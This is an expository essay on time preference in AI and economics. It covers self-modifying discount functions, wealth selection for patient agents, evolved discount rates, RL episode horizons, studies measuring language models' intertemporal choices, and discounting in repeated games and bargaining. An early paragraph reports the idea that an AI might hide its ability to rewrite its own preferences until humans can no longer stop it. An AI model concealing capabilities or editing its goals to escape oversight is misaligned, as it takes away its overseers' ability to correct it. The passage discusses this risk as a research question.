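A hyperbolic discounter has a better reason to edit itself, because it expects its later self to abandon its plans. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Miller and Yampolskiy, 2019) gives the example of an AI that weights money t days away by 1/(1 + t). On Monday, it values 30 units on Wednesday at 10 and 16 units on Tuesday at 8, so it plans to wait for the 30. On Tuesday, it takes the 16 because the 30 units are then worth only 15 to it.

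The AI can prevent this on Monday by changing its weights to

1/(1 + t + m)

where m is the number of days since the change. On Tuesday m = 1, so the two sums are still worth 8 and 10, and it waits.

The new weights count from a fixed date, like those in Ahmed's example, so the AI also becomes more patient as it ages. A thousand years after the edit, it would give a benefit another thousand years away half the weight of an immediate one, compared with about 1/365,000 without the edit. The AI makes the change because it wants its later self to keep the two-to-one ratio it already gave those dates on Monday, not because it has come to care more about the far future.

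Miller and Yampolskiy give several reasons why an AI might not make this edit, at least at first. Its designers may have blocked such changes, or it may want to hide its ability to make them until humans can no longer stop it. It could also control its later self in other ways, such as by leaving it less intelligent or less informed, so that it trusts the original plan more than its own judgement.

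Relativity causes a further problem, because m depends on a clock. Suppose that a century after the edit, an AI sends a copy of itself on a journey at 99% of the speed of light. The copy returns after 100 years by the original's clock but only 14 by its own. The original now discounts at about 0.5% a year and the copy at about 0.9%, so they disagree about how much to save.

Miller and Yampolskiy think that an AI whose utility function emerges unpredictably from its code will almost certainly have inconsistent preferences, since most ways of discounting are inconsistent. But they count the possible discount functions without considering which ones designers and training tend to produce. They also urge programmers to choose consistent preferences where they can. That would make an AI more predictable, but it wouldn't make it patient. If Omohundro is right, an AI that discounts at a steady rate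 of 3% would try to keep that rate.

### Patient investors get richer

Even if no agent ever becomes more patient, patient agents may end up owning nearly everything. Suppose the investor with ρ = 3% has a rival that also earns 5% and has logarithmic welfare but discounts at only 1%. The rival consumes 1% of its wealth a year, so its wealth grows at 4%, compared with 2% for the first investor. If they start out equally rich, then after t years the patient investor is richer by a factor of

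e^((0.04 − 0.02)t)

This is about 7 after 100 years and 22,000 after 500. The patient investor starts by consuming a third as much as the other but overtakes it after 55 years. Even if it began with 1% of their combined wealth, it would own half within about 230 years.

Frank Ramsey conjectured that society would eventually divide into patient households that own all the capital and impatient ones that own none. *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium* (Becker, 1980) showed that wealth ends up with the most patient households if every household has a constant discount rate. Mitra and Sorger (2013) confirmed Ramsey's conjecture for a model in which nobody can borrow, and found that the most patient household owns all the capital after a finite time.

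The economist Takashi Hayashi notes that the return on capital falls in these models as people accumulate more capital. Once the return drops from 5% to below 3%, an investor who consumes 3% of its wealth a year spends more than it earns. The patient investor keeps saving until the return reaches 1%.

These results depend on several assumptions, and small changes have large effects over 500 years:

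| Change to the example | Result after 500 years |
|---|---|
| None | The patient investor is 22,000 times richer |
| The patient investor loses 1% of its wealth a year to theft or special taxes | The patient investor is 148 times richer |
| The patient investor's successors consume 3% a year from year 100 | The patient investor's successors are 7 times richer |
| The impatient investor earns 7.5% a year | The impatient investor is 12 times richer |

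A large fortune attracts thieves and tax collectors, so the investors who save the most may have the most trouble keeping their property secure. Human dynasties also lose wealth when heirs spend what their grandparents saved. An AI that could preserve its goals and pass them to its copies would have less of this problem, which is a reason to expect selection for patience to work better on AIs than it has on families.

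New arrivals can also weaken the result. In *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, Bouché and Pakhnin study an economy where new people keep arriving with no wealth. Depending on the conditions, either the most patient people own all the capital or less patient people also own some.

Saving makes agents richer, but an agent that saves more isn't necessarily more patient. By the Ramsey equation, an investor's consumption grows at (r − δ)/η, where r is the return on investment, δ is the investor's pure time preference, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At a return of 5%, consumption grows at 1.7% a year for an investor with δ = 0 and η = 3, and at 3% for one with δ = 2% and η = 1. If they started with equal wealth, the less patient investor would be nearly 800 times richer after 500 years.

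Selection can also only favour agents that exist. If the most patient investor in the world discounts at 1% a year, it may come to own everything and still give almost no weight to welfare a thousand years away.

### What natural selection has favoured

Our ancestors competed for descendants instead of wealth, and their descendants discount the future. The anthropologist Alan Rogers (1994), in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, tried to derive the rate. Suppose a mother can give up a benefit now so that her daughter will get one a generation later, at the same age. The daughter shares half of her genes, so natural selection favours the sacrifice only if the daughter's benefit is more than twice as large. If the population isn't growing and a generation lasts T years, the break-even discount rate i satisfies e^(iT) = 2, so

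i = (ln 2)/T

With a generation of 28.9 years, as in Taiwan in 1906, this is 2.4% a year.

Rogers also allowed for uncertainty about which relative would benefit. He estimated that a 20-year-old woman should discount at 5.9% a year over the next five years but at an average of 3.2% over the next twenty. For delays of more than 50 years, people of all ages should discount at about 2%. These rates depend mostly on how old the person will be when the benefit arrives, so they don't cause preference reversals.

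The 2% figure may be wrong. Robson and Szentes (2008), in a comment on Rogers's *Evolution of time preference by natural selection*, accept his basic insight but argue that his utility function doesn't produce evolutionarily stable behaviour. Rogers also assumes that parents make a particular kind of transfer to their children, which needn't happen.

Robson and Samuelson (2008), in *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty*, instead start from the evolutionary disadvantage of having a child later. The parent may die first, and the population may grow in the meantime, so that the child makes up a smaller share of it. If people face only individual risks, selection therefore favours discounting at the population growth rate plus the death rate. Among hunter-gatherers, annual mortality is about 1% at age ten and 4% at age sixty, and for most of our history the population hardly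 grew. This suggests an annual discount rate of 1% to 4%, well below the 12% to 20% that some studies of modern people report.

Robson and Samuelson suggest that shared disasters, such as epidemics and terrible winters, may explain part of the gap. Suppose people normally die at a rate of 2% a year, but about once a century a disaster kills 90% of the population. The population has to grow by 2.3% a year between disasters to stay steady in the long run. A parent who delays a birth competes against that growth and faces the ordinary 2% death rate, so selection favours a discount rate of 4.3%. The disasters don't change this, because they shrink every family in the same proportion. Someone who looked only at the long-run averages would find no growth and a death rate of 2.9%, and might conclude that people were too impatient.

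Selection over thousands of generations favors whoever has the most descendants in the long run, and it can produce impatience because discounting can be a way to have more of them. Early births are valuable because those children can have children of their own, just as one of the investors discussed earlier wanted money early so that it had longer to grow.

If we apply this model to software, AIs that compete by copying themselves could evolve to be very impatient at first. If their numbers double every year, selection favours a discount rate of at least 69% a year. Once copies fill the available computers, growth stops and the favoured rate falls to the rate at which AIs are deleted or destroyed, which could be very low if they keep good backups.

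### Will competition produce long views?

In the Overcoming Bias post *Long Views Are Coming*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that competition will eventually favour agents that care about the distant future and can plan for it. Predators plan for part of a chase. Farmers became able to plan for a year, saving grain for the winter and spring, only after a lot of cultural selection. Organizations can now manage modest plans for a few years but do badly with longer ones. If competition continues long enough, Hanson expects agents with longer views to emerge and dominate the rest. He would consider the day this happens one of the most important in history, because the future would no longer be neglected.

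Hanson thinks we plan badly over long periods partly because nobody holds planners to account. A failed five-year plan could wreck a planner's career, but someone with a fifty-year plan can retire comfortably before it fails. He suggests betting markets on long-term outcomes as one remedy. He also considers freeing some organizations from tight human control and letting competition select the ones with the best long views. He admits he is uneasy about creating powerful entities that disagree with living people, but fears that the alternative is permanent neglect of the future.

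Competition would select for patience slowly, because long-term plans take longer to show results. Five centuries allow a hundred rounds of five-year plans but only ten of fifty-year plans. Competition might also end before it has made agents patient. If an impatient AI gained uncontested power and locked in its values, no patient rival could later displace it.

Hanson calls the competition a "race to the top" because each country, firm or family gains by learning to plan further ahead. This is plausible for investments whose returns a group keeps. But a group that pays to prevent human extinction also saves its rivals, who can spend their own money on growth instead. Competition may therefore produce agents that plan carefully to control resources in the year 3000 but do little to prevent extinction before then. Hanson acknowledges that coordination failures could lead to bad outcomes.

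### How training shapes an AI's horizon

Designers can influence an AI's time horizon even without competition. In reinforcement learning, they often divide training into episodes and count only rewards received before an episode ends. They may also use a discount factor γ to give less weight to later rewards within the episode.

Suppose an AI runs a factory in episodes of 30 days. At the start of an episode, it can service a machine at a cost of 1 or skip the service and cause a breakdown that costs 20. If the breakdown would come on day 20 and the discount factor γ is 0.99 per day, its discounted cost is 16.4, so training favours the service. If γ is 0.99 per hour, the breakdown is 480 hours away and its discounted cost is 0.16, so training favours skipping the service. If the breakdown wouldn't come until day 40, training favours skipping the service for any γ, because the episode ends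 first.

These settings determine which behaviour training rewards, but several goals can lead to that behaviour. When the breakdown would come on day 20 and γ is 0.99 per day, an AI will service the machine whether it cares only about this month's output, cares about the factory's output over the next century, or simply likes well-oiled machines. All three AIs get the same reward, so training does not favour one over another. They would behave differently if someone later asked them whether to sell the machine for cash.

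Training can distinguish them if some choices have consequences after the episode ends. If the AI with the century-long goal keeps giving up reward to prevent breakdowns on day 40, training pushes it towards a shorter horizon. The strength of that push depends on how often such choices come up and how much reward the AI gives up each time.

Evolution can produce goals that are very different from the criterion it selects for. Robson and Samuelson note that people don't work out how each decision will affect their number of descendants. Evolution gave us preferences for things like food, shelter and status, which led to descendants in the environment where we evolved. Hanson similarly notes that machine-learning systems selected for how a game ends mostly do well by reacting to their immediate situation.

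In some systems, the discount factor does shape every choice. An agent trained by Q-learning, a common method of reinforcement learning, estimates the discounted future reward of each action and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. But the discount factor is built into those estimates, so the agent has no separate discount rate to defend or rewrite. *AGI Safety Literature Review* lists Q-learning agents among those to which the argument for goal preservation does not apply.

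A language model also learns from text written by people, most of whom discount the future. It might therefore choose an earlier reward over a larger later one even if its designers never discounted rewards in training. We have to test its choices to find out how patient it is.

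## How do current language models trade present against future?

Researchers usually measure a language model's patience with the same kind of questions psychologists ask people. A typical question is whether to take $80 today or $85 in 157 days. It comes from a set of 27 such choices that the psychologist Kris Kirby and his colleagues published in 1999. Researchers still use the set widely, according to *Does cross-modal discounting generalize to non-WEIRD cultures?* (2025).

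Suppose someone discounts hyperbolically and finds a smaller amount S now exactly as attractive as a larger amount L after a delay of D. Then S = L/(1 + kD), so

k = (L/S − 1) / D

For $80 and $85 this gives k = 0.0004 per day. Anyone who takes the $80 has a higher k, and anyone who waits has a lower one. Each further question narrows the range.

### A hyperbolic curve can be steep

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) covered longer delays in *Utility Engineering*. They had models choose between $1,000 now and anything from 0.5 to 30 times as much after 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the later amount at which a model was equally likely to choose either option. If that amount was $2,000 after a year, the model's weight on money a year away was 0.5. They left out models whose answers didn't produce a consistent curve, and fitted both an exponential and a hyperbolic curve to each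 of the others.

For OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o, the hyperbolic curve fit closely and the exponential curve fit badly. As models' scores on a broad test of knowledge rose, the hyperbolic fit improved and the exponential fit got worse. Mazeika and colleagues infer that larger models "place considerable weight on future value", because hyperbolic discounting reduces the value of distant outcomes less than exponential discounting does.

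But the shape of a discount curve doesn't determine how steep it is. A hyperbolic discounter with k = 1 per month gives money five years away a weight of under 2%, while an exponential discounter at 1% a year gives it 95%.

The inference works better when the hyperbolic and exponential curves agree over short delays, because the exponential curve then falls much further over a thousand years. But the questions only covered delays of up to 60 months, so a model whose weights followed the hyperbola for five years and then dropped to zero would have given the same answers.

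The trend also covers only the models with orderly answers. People discount hyperbolically in similar tests, as Mazeika and colleagues point out, though few of them do much planning for the distant future. Larger models may simply be better at reproducing this human pattern.

### Are the models more patient than people?

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, gave Kirby's questions to two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, and to a Gemini and a Claude model. By default, they told the Qwen models to answer as a 35-year-old with a stable job and average finances. They compared the results with Kirby's figures for heroin patients and for people who didn't use drugs:

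| Who answered | k per day | Delay that halves a reward's value | Amount in 90 days worth $100 now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Gemini, Claude | 0.0016 | 625 days | $114 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | 400 days | $123 |
| People who didn't use drugs | 0.013 | 77 days | $217 |
| Heroin patients | 0.025 | 40 days | $325 |

The questions give delays in days, so k is per day. If k were per year, a reward would take 625 years to lose half its value, and these models would be very far-sighted.

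Rios-Sialer and colleagues say the models' answers suggest "extreme patience", which is fair only in comparison with the human subjects. A model with k = 0.0016 would take $100 today over $110 in three months. An agent with no pure time preference that could save at 4% a year would wait three months for anything above $101.

Three models have exactly the same k because Kirby's method can assign only a limited set of values. The 27 questions have indifference values of k that fall into nine groups, and the method assigns each person the midpoint between neighbouring values that best matches their answers. One group lies near 0.0010 (for example, $67 now or $75 in 119 days) and the next near 0.0025 ($69 now or $85 in 91 days). Their geometric midpoint is √(0.0010 × 0.0025), or 0.0016. A model that takes the $67 but waits for the $85 would therefore score 0.0016 whether its true k was 0.0011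 or 0.0024. So the three models needn't be equally patient, and one or two answers could account for the gap between them and Qwen3-4B.

### Searching for the exact switching point

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tried a finer method on the two Qwen models. For each question, they kept the immediate reward and the delay fixed and varied the later reward, up to 20 times the immediate one, to find the dollar amount at which the model switched from "now" to "later".

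By this method, the same models look *less* patient than people. The median k was 0.018 for Qwen3-4B and 0.057 for Qwen3-8B, compared with 0.013 for the human subjects. But the figure for Qwen3-8B rests on only eight questions, because the search found no switching point for the other 19.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues treat a missing switching point as a sign of extreme impatience, and sometimes it clearly is. When Qwen3-4B had to write out its reasoning first, it turned down $620 in a week for $31 today. When it had earlier turned down $85, it gave the risk of inflation as one reason.

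This can't be the whole explanation, though. In one condition, Qwen3-8B played a heroin patient in treatment and reasoned before answering. It chose to wait on 22 of the 27 original questions, yet 14 questions had no switching point, so on at least nine of those 14 it had already chosen to wait for the original amount. On one question it chose $54 in 117 days over $54 immediately, because the delay "might help with impulse control".

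Other answers were unstable in a different way. Playing the same patient, Qwen3-4B chose $47 today over $924 in 160 days, but chose to wait when the later amount rose to $925. Both times, it gave nearly identical written reasons for taking the money now.

k is hard to interpret for a model like this. On the original questionnaire, a single k accounted for 89% of Qwen3-4B's answers and 93% of Qwen3-8B's, not far below the 96% for Kirby's subjects without an addiction. Those answers alone would have given us little reason to suspect a problem.

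### Choosing a payment that arrives too late

In a different test, Rios-Sialer and colleagues checked whether models can take a deadline into account. They offered 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum ($100,000, $300,000 or $500,000) in ten years. In most versions of the question, they told the model to choose the option with the greatest benefit within a stated period. If that period was one, two or five years, only the $20,000 would arrive in time.

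The model they studied most closely, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, chose the ten-year payment in 47% to 53% of these cases. The split was close to even because the model nearly always picked whichever option came first, not because it chose at random. When the researchers swapped the order, it chose the same payment in at most 6% of pairs.

Some leading models did much better, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and the Claude models, all of which chose the payment that would arrive in time in 95% to 100% of cases. The table shows how often five of the models chose the ten-year payment:

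| Model | Deadline of 1 to 5 years | No deadline, six-month payment listed first | No deadline, ten-year payment listed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 47–53% | 92% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0–3% | 100% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 94% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 96% | 92% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0–3% | 92% | 83% |

Rios-Sialer and colleagues think the Claude models succeeded by following a crude rule, "under ten years, take the short-term option", rather than by working out which payment would arrive in time. The larger payment always came after exactly ten years, so the rule and the correct reasoning give the same answers, and the test can't show which one the models used. Moving that payment to year four and setting a five-year deadline would make the answers differ.

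The smaller Claude models' answers depended on the order of the options when the deadline was 20 or 50 years, and this is cited as evidence for the crude rule. But both payments would arrive by then, so the deadline no longer determined which one to choose. The same models were just as sensitive to order when there was no deadline. They may have understood the deadlines but had no stable preference between the two payments.

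An agent doesn't need patience to pass this test. Even one that cared only about next week could work out which payment would arrive within two years. The questions without a deadline are more informative about time preference, at least for models whose answers don't depend much on the order.

Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 always waited for $300,000 or $500,000. When the later payment was $100,000, Opus waited 81% of the time and GPT-5.4 only 62.5%. An exponential discounter should wait for the $100,000 if its discount rate on money is below

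ρ = ln(100,000/20,000) / 9.5 ≈ 17% a year

since the two payments are nine and a half years apart. So if we take GPT-5.4's choices at face value, it discounts money at a little under 17% a year, well above ordinary returns on savings. We probably shouldn't take them entirely at face value, because some versions of the question emphasized long-term thinking and others didn't.

### Patience or arithmetic?

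Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, found a stranger pattern. They varied the delay and the premium for waiting, and fitted the probability of choosing the later reward as

P(later) = σ(b₀ + b₁d + b₂r)

where σ is the logistic function, d is the delay and r is the premium as a fraction of the sooner reward. The premium that makes the two options equally attractive is r = −(b₀ + b₁d)/b₂. For an ordinary discounter, b₁ is negative and b₂ is positive, so a longer wait requires a larger premium. For Qwen3-4B with its reasoning mode switched on, the required premium *fell* as the delay grew. Qwen3-8B showed the usual pattern, though it hardly discounted short delays.

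The smaller model's curve more likely reflects poor handling of delays than a preference for being paid later, which is what the curve implies if taken literally. The same model came close to maximizing expected value when choosing between a sure sum and a gamble, so a model can evidently weigh probabilities well even if it weighs time poorly. Tak and colleagues also found that models were more consistent when they reasoned before answering.

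The gambling results suggest another way to misread these tests. A model that treats the question as arithmetic and picks the bigger number will look extremely patient when it is really ignoring the delay. It would wait for $85 rather than take $80 whether the delay was 157 days or 157 years.

### Whose preferences are these?

The tests also differ in whose choice the model is making. Rios-Sialer and colleagues had the Qwen models play a person with average finances. *Artificial Finance* (2025) used survey questions that included the statement "I am interested in your own preference." One asked how much money in ten years would be as attractive as $100 now. In *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2026), a user who had been offered money now or later asked the model which to choose.

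A model could reasonably answer these three questions differently. It might advise a user to wait because most people can afford to, but take the money sooner when playing a 35-year-old who needs the cash. When answering for itself, it might have no use for money.

Prompts that encourage one answer can also shift the results. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a model's choices changed between prompts that favoured the future and prompts that favoured the present. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini, chose later rewards when the prompt favoured the future, but they adjusted only partly to the identity or location of the person they were choosing for.

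Mazyaki and colleagues also report that models which reasoned correctly about time were future-oriented when they chose in the role of AI decision-makers. This comes closer to measuring the models' own patience, but they may still be drawing on what people have written about machines, just as Qwen3-8B seems to have drawn on recovery literature when it played someone in treatment.

Newer models can be just as sensitive to wording. In *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time*, He, Goethals and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on how much money should persuade a user to accept a one-hour delay to an appointment. The offers ranged from $1 to $25, and the test covered users in 193 countries. Under two wordings, Mistral Large 3's answers averaged between $9 and $18 depending on the continent, but under a third it gave $25 for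 every country.

This shows how a model might arrive at an answer about time, though it doesn't test discounting, because an hour in a waiting room uses up the user's time regardless of when the appointment happens. For DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, differences in average income explained more than 80% of the variation between countries, while a survey-based measure of each population's patience explained less than 30%. These models seem to have estimated what an hour of the user's time is worth.

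### Changing a model's patience from inside

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also looked for time preference in the internal activity of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the lists of numbers that each layer of the model passes on as it processes text. They found that these numbers place time horizons in order, from seconds to centuries. The numbers therefore distinguish times much more finely than the model's choices in the deadline test would suggest.

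They then averaged the activity for long-term answers, subtracted the average for immediate ones, and added a multiple of the difference to the model's activity as it ran. On 20 test questions, the best setting multiplied the odds of long-term over immediate answers by about 3.4. Subtracting the difference shifted the model the other way. In open-ended writing, the model moved between emergency plans and long-term strategy. Larger multiples made the writing worse.

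They call the evidence that steering works "suggestive". If it holds up, designers could adjust how patiently a model answers without retraining it. A change in its answers wouldn't show whether the model valued later outcomes or had only become more likely to write about them.

### From next year's money to the year 3000

Even if future tests removed all these problems, and a model gave stable answers on its own behalf regardless of wording, its choices about money over a few years would reveal little about how much it valued the far future.

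An agent that discounts money exponentially at 15% a year and one that does so at 0.1% would both wait ten years for $100,000 rather than take $20,000 in six months. If they discounted everything at those rates, the first would give an outcome a thousand years away a weight of about 10⁻⁶⁵ and the second a weight of 0.37. Finer questions about the next decade could distinguish the two agents, but they couldn't show whether either would keep the same rate for a thousand years.

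Agents with very different final goals can also make the same choice about money, like the two kinds of investor Steve Rayhawk imagined. Even an agent that cares about nothing beyond next year might accept a later payment because its user told it to maximize the total. A model answering as a 35-year-old has another reason to ignore the year 3000, since that person will be dead by then.

Researchers could instead ask models whether to save one person today or two in a thousand years, with both outcomes certain. This would remove interest rates and extinction risk as reasons to favor the present. But a model trained on much of what philosophers have written could repeat Sidgwick's argument for impartiality without acting on it.

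A model's actions would be better evidence, particularly if it had to give something up. Rios-Sialer and colleagues list tests on agents and on multi-turn exchanges among the directions for future work. Suppose an AI agent has a fixed amount of computing time to add a feature to a program. It could use a tenth of that time to write documentation that will help only the people who maintain the program in five years. If it does, it may be acting for the sake of later results or just copying the habits of good programmers. To find out which, researchers could tell it that the owner will delete the program next week. An agent acting for the sake of later results would then stop writing documentation, while one acting out of habit would continue.

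## When does patience sustain cooperation?

Patience affects how an agent treats others as well as how it plans for itself. Suppose two companies fish the same lake and agree not to overfish. Both do better if they keep the agreement, but either could earn more this year by breaking it. The other company would then overfish in later years too. An impatient company gives those years little weight, so it has more reason to break the agreement.

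Game theorists study this problem with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each gets R = 3. If both defect, each gets P = 1. If only one defects, the defector gets T = 5 and the other player gets S = 0. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, so two selfish players who meet only once will both defect and get 1 each.

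### The threat of retaliation

If the players meet again and again, each can cooperate until the other defects and then defect forever. Let γ be the discount factor per round. A player who keeps cooperating gets 3 in every round. One who defects gets 5 once and 1 in every later round. Cooperating is at least as good if

R/(1 − γ) ≥ T + γP/(1 − γ)

which simplifies to

γ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

or 0.5 with these payoffs. At γ = 0.4, defecting is worth 5.7 and cooperating only 5. At γ = 0.9, defecting is worth 14 and cooperating 30.

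If γ is below 0.5, no harsher threat could sustain mutual cooperation, because a player can always get at least 1 per round by defecting. Less patient players could still take turns, with one defecting while the other cooperates. The player whose turn it is to cooperate gets 0 now, 5 in the next round, and so on, which is worth at least as much as 1 in every round if γ is at least 0.25.

### Will the players meet again?

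The discount factor γ combines patience with the chance of another meeting. If an agent discounts at ρ a year, rounds are Δ years apart, and each round has a probability q of being followed by another, then

γ = q·e^(−ρΔ)

A civilization that discounts at 0.1% a year but sees only a 40% chance of meeting its partner again next year has γ ≈ 0.4, so it should defect. A much less patient agent in a secure relationship could be a more reliable partner.

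Experimenters use this equivalence to control people's discount factors by ending games at random. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) did the same with language models in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, using the payoffs above. They set the chance that a match ended after each round at 10%, 25% or 75%, which corresponds to a γ of 0.9, 0.75 or 0.25. In the 75% condition, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash defected, while OpenAI's GPT-4o mini kept cooperating even though γ was far too low to sustain mutual cooperation. These are small, older models, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

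Some of the models' reasoning about time was also poor. In a match with a 25% chance of ending after each round, Gemini justified defecting by the need to collect points in the short term. Its opponent was a program that copies the other player's last move but forgives a defection 10% of the time. Even if Gemini had just defected, cooperating from then on would have been worth about 9.3 points and defecting forever only 5.6. (Gemini couldn't be sure what strategy it faced, of course.)

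Patience can't sustain cooperation between selfish players if both know which round will be the last. Nobody can retaliate after that round, so both defect in it. That leaves them no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models play ten-round games of this kind. GPT-5 Nano cooperated less than 2.7% of the time in every round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in round ten, compared with the 10% to 20% typical of people.

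Affonso suggests that the Claude models may value cooperation for its own sake, but concedes that they may not have worked backwards from the end. Either way, their behaviour in the last round isn't evidence of patience, since there were no later rounds for it to affect.

### Patience permits bad outcomes too

The folk theorem, a well-known result in game theory, describes which outcomes patient players can sustain when a game has no known end. In *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) define a player's reservation value as the lowest payoff the others can hold that player to. They prove that if two players are patient enough, any feasible pair of average payoffs above their reservation values can arise in equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. With more than two players, the result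 needs a further condition that lets the group reward those who carry out punishments.

In our game the reservation value is 1, so players who average 3 each can be in equilibrium. Players who always defect can be too, because neither gains by cooperating alone. Patience can also support exploitation. Suppose Alice defects in three of every five rounds while Bob cooperates in all five. She averages 4.2 and he averages 1.2. If he ever refuses, she will defect forever and he will get only 1 per round. At γ = 0.99, Bob does better by accepting this arrangement, but he might not if he were less patient.

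The theorem therefore doesn't predict that patient agents will cooperate. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled experiments on 2,415 people. For one set of payoffs, they estimate that raising the chance of another round from 10.5% to 89.5% increases cooperation in the opening round from 49% to 62% in people's first repeated game, and from 20% to 81% by their fifteenth. Even experienced players often defect when cooperation is an equilibrium, and cooperation becomes common only when it is worth the risk that the other player will defect.

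We can see how patience affects that bet by supposing that Alice's partner will either always defect or cooperate until she defects. If p is the probability that the partner is willing to cooperate, Alice does better to try cooperation than to defect throughout when

p ≥ (1 − γ)/(3γ − 1)

At γ = 0.5, she has to be certain that her partner will reciprocate. At γ = 0.6 she needs a 50% chance, at 0.9 about 6%, and at 0.99 only 0.5%. If her partner is a defector, she loses one point in the first round and then defects too. That loss is small compared with what a patient player can gain from a long partnership.

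### How long does retaliation take?

Shorter rounds raise γ, so very impatient agents can cooperate if they meet often enough. Two agents who meet daily can sustain cooperation even if they halve the weight they give their future welfare for each day of delay. They would give welfare a year from now a weight of about 10⁻¹¹⁰. An AI's reliability in everyday dealings is therefore weak evidence that it cares about the far future.

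Meeting more often helps only if it brings retaliation sooner. A company that secretly pollutes a shared lake may meet its neighbour every day for twenty years before the neighbour finds out. Suppose payoffs arrive continuously and a defector enjoys T for L years before the other player retaliates. Defecting is then worth the same as a steady payoff of

(1 − e^(−ρL))T + e^(−ρL)P

This is no better than R if

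e^(−ρL) ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = 0.5

so L can be at most (ln 2)/ρ. That is 69 years at a discount rate of 1% and 693 years at 0.1%. At 5% it is 14 years, so the company would pollute.

For civilizations around different stars, the speed of light sets a minimum delay between defection and retaliation taking effect. Suppose two of them send each other useful discoveries by radio and one stops. If they are d light years apart, the other notices after d years and stops sending too, but the defector keeps receiving discoveries for another d years, so the total delay is 2d years. If retaliation requires sending probes at a tenth of light speed, the probes take 10d years to arrive and the total delay is 11d years.

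| Discount rate per year | Longest delay that sustains cooperation | Farthest partner, if retaliation travels at light speed | Farthest partner, if it travels at a tenth of light speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 years | 35 light years | 6.3 light years |
| 0.1% | 693 years | 347 light years | 63 light years |
| One in a million | 693,000 years | 347,000 light years | 63,000 light years |

Civilizations at opposite edges of the Milky Way could sustain cooperation by radio only if they discounted the future by less than about 0.00035% a year. If the relationship also has a 0.1% yearly risk of ending for other reasons, cooperation can't be sustained with a delay of more than 693 years, even between civilizations with no pure time preference.

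Fast minds that discount by experienced time would find cooperation even harder to sustain. At 1% per experienced year, an AI that thinks a thousand times as fast as we do can tolerate a delay of only 25 days. That is enough for cooperation with a partner near Neptune, about four light hours away, but not with one at the nearest star, because signals there and back take more than eight years.

Each distant partner might shorten the delay by stationing automated representatives near the other, with the power to retaliate on the spot. The partners would have to protect these representatives, because a civilization planning to defect could attack them first. Agents that can destroy each other outright face a further problem, because a destroyed victim can't retaliate.

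### Patience that someone else chooses

Language models can exchange offers within seconds on behalf of companies that plan over years. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) therefore separate a model's patience per round from its owner's patience in real time. They ran 9,840 negotiations between buyers and sellers, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The models took turns making offers for up to ten rounds. In the main experiment, the researchers told both models each side's discount factor, which was 0.9, 0.7 or 0.4 per round.

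Patience matters here because the side that can better afford to wait can demand more. In a standard model by the economist Ariel Rubinstein, two players with discount factors γ₁ and γ₂ take turns proposing how to divide a sum. Player 1 proposes first. Let x be the share that player 1 keeps when proposing and y the share that player 2 keeps. Each offers the other just enough to make waiting a round pointless, so 1 − x = γ₂y and 1 − y = γ₁x. Solving these gives

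x = (1 − γ₂)/(1 − γ₁γ₂)

In theory, if both players' discount factors are 0.9, player 1 gets a 53% share. If player 2's factor falls to 0.4, player 1's share rises to 94%. The language models did not follow this theory closely, but the stated discount factors still accounted for 90% of the variation in shares that Liang and Xu's design explained.

If a round takes ten seconds, a discount factor of 0.9 per round means that a deal loses half its value in about 66 seconds. No company is that impatient, although waiting for human approval could stretch a round to days. A company can also choose which discount factor to tell its model, and the true one doesn't always earn the most. When Liang and Xu set the owner's true factor at 0.9, all nine models earned the most on average as sellers if told 0.9. As buyers, five of the nine earned more if told that they were less patient. When the true factor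 was 0.7, seven of the nine did better as sellers if told 0.9.

An AI negotiator's apparent patience may therefore be a bargaining tactic. Liang and Xu held the other side's instructions fixed and disclosed both discount factors, so we don't know what would happen if both owners chose their factors strategically or hid them. A discount factor chosen for one negotiation could also do damage elsewhere. For example, an AI that kept γ = 0.4 in the repeated prisoner's dilemma would defect against a supplier that its owner wanted to keep for decades.

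### Selling the far future

Differences in patience also let agents trade. Suppose two agents with discount factors (γ) of 0.5 and 0.9 share one unit of value per period. We can compare their gains by multiplying each agent's discounted total by 1 − γ, so that receiving the whole unit every period forever is worth 1 to either agent.

| Division | Value to the impatient agent (γ = 0.5) | Value to the patient agent (γ = 0.9) |
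|---|---|---|
| Equal split in every period | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Impatient agent gets the first period, patient agent the rest | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Impatient agent gets the first two periods, patient agent the rest | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Impatient agent gets the first three periods, patient agent the rest | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Patient agent gets the first two periods, impatient agent the rest | 0.25 | 0.19 |

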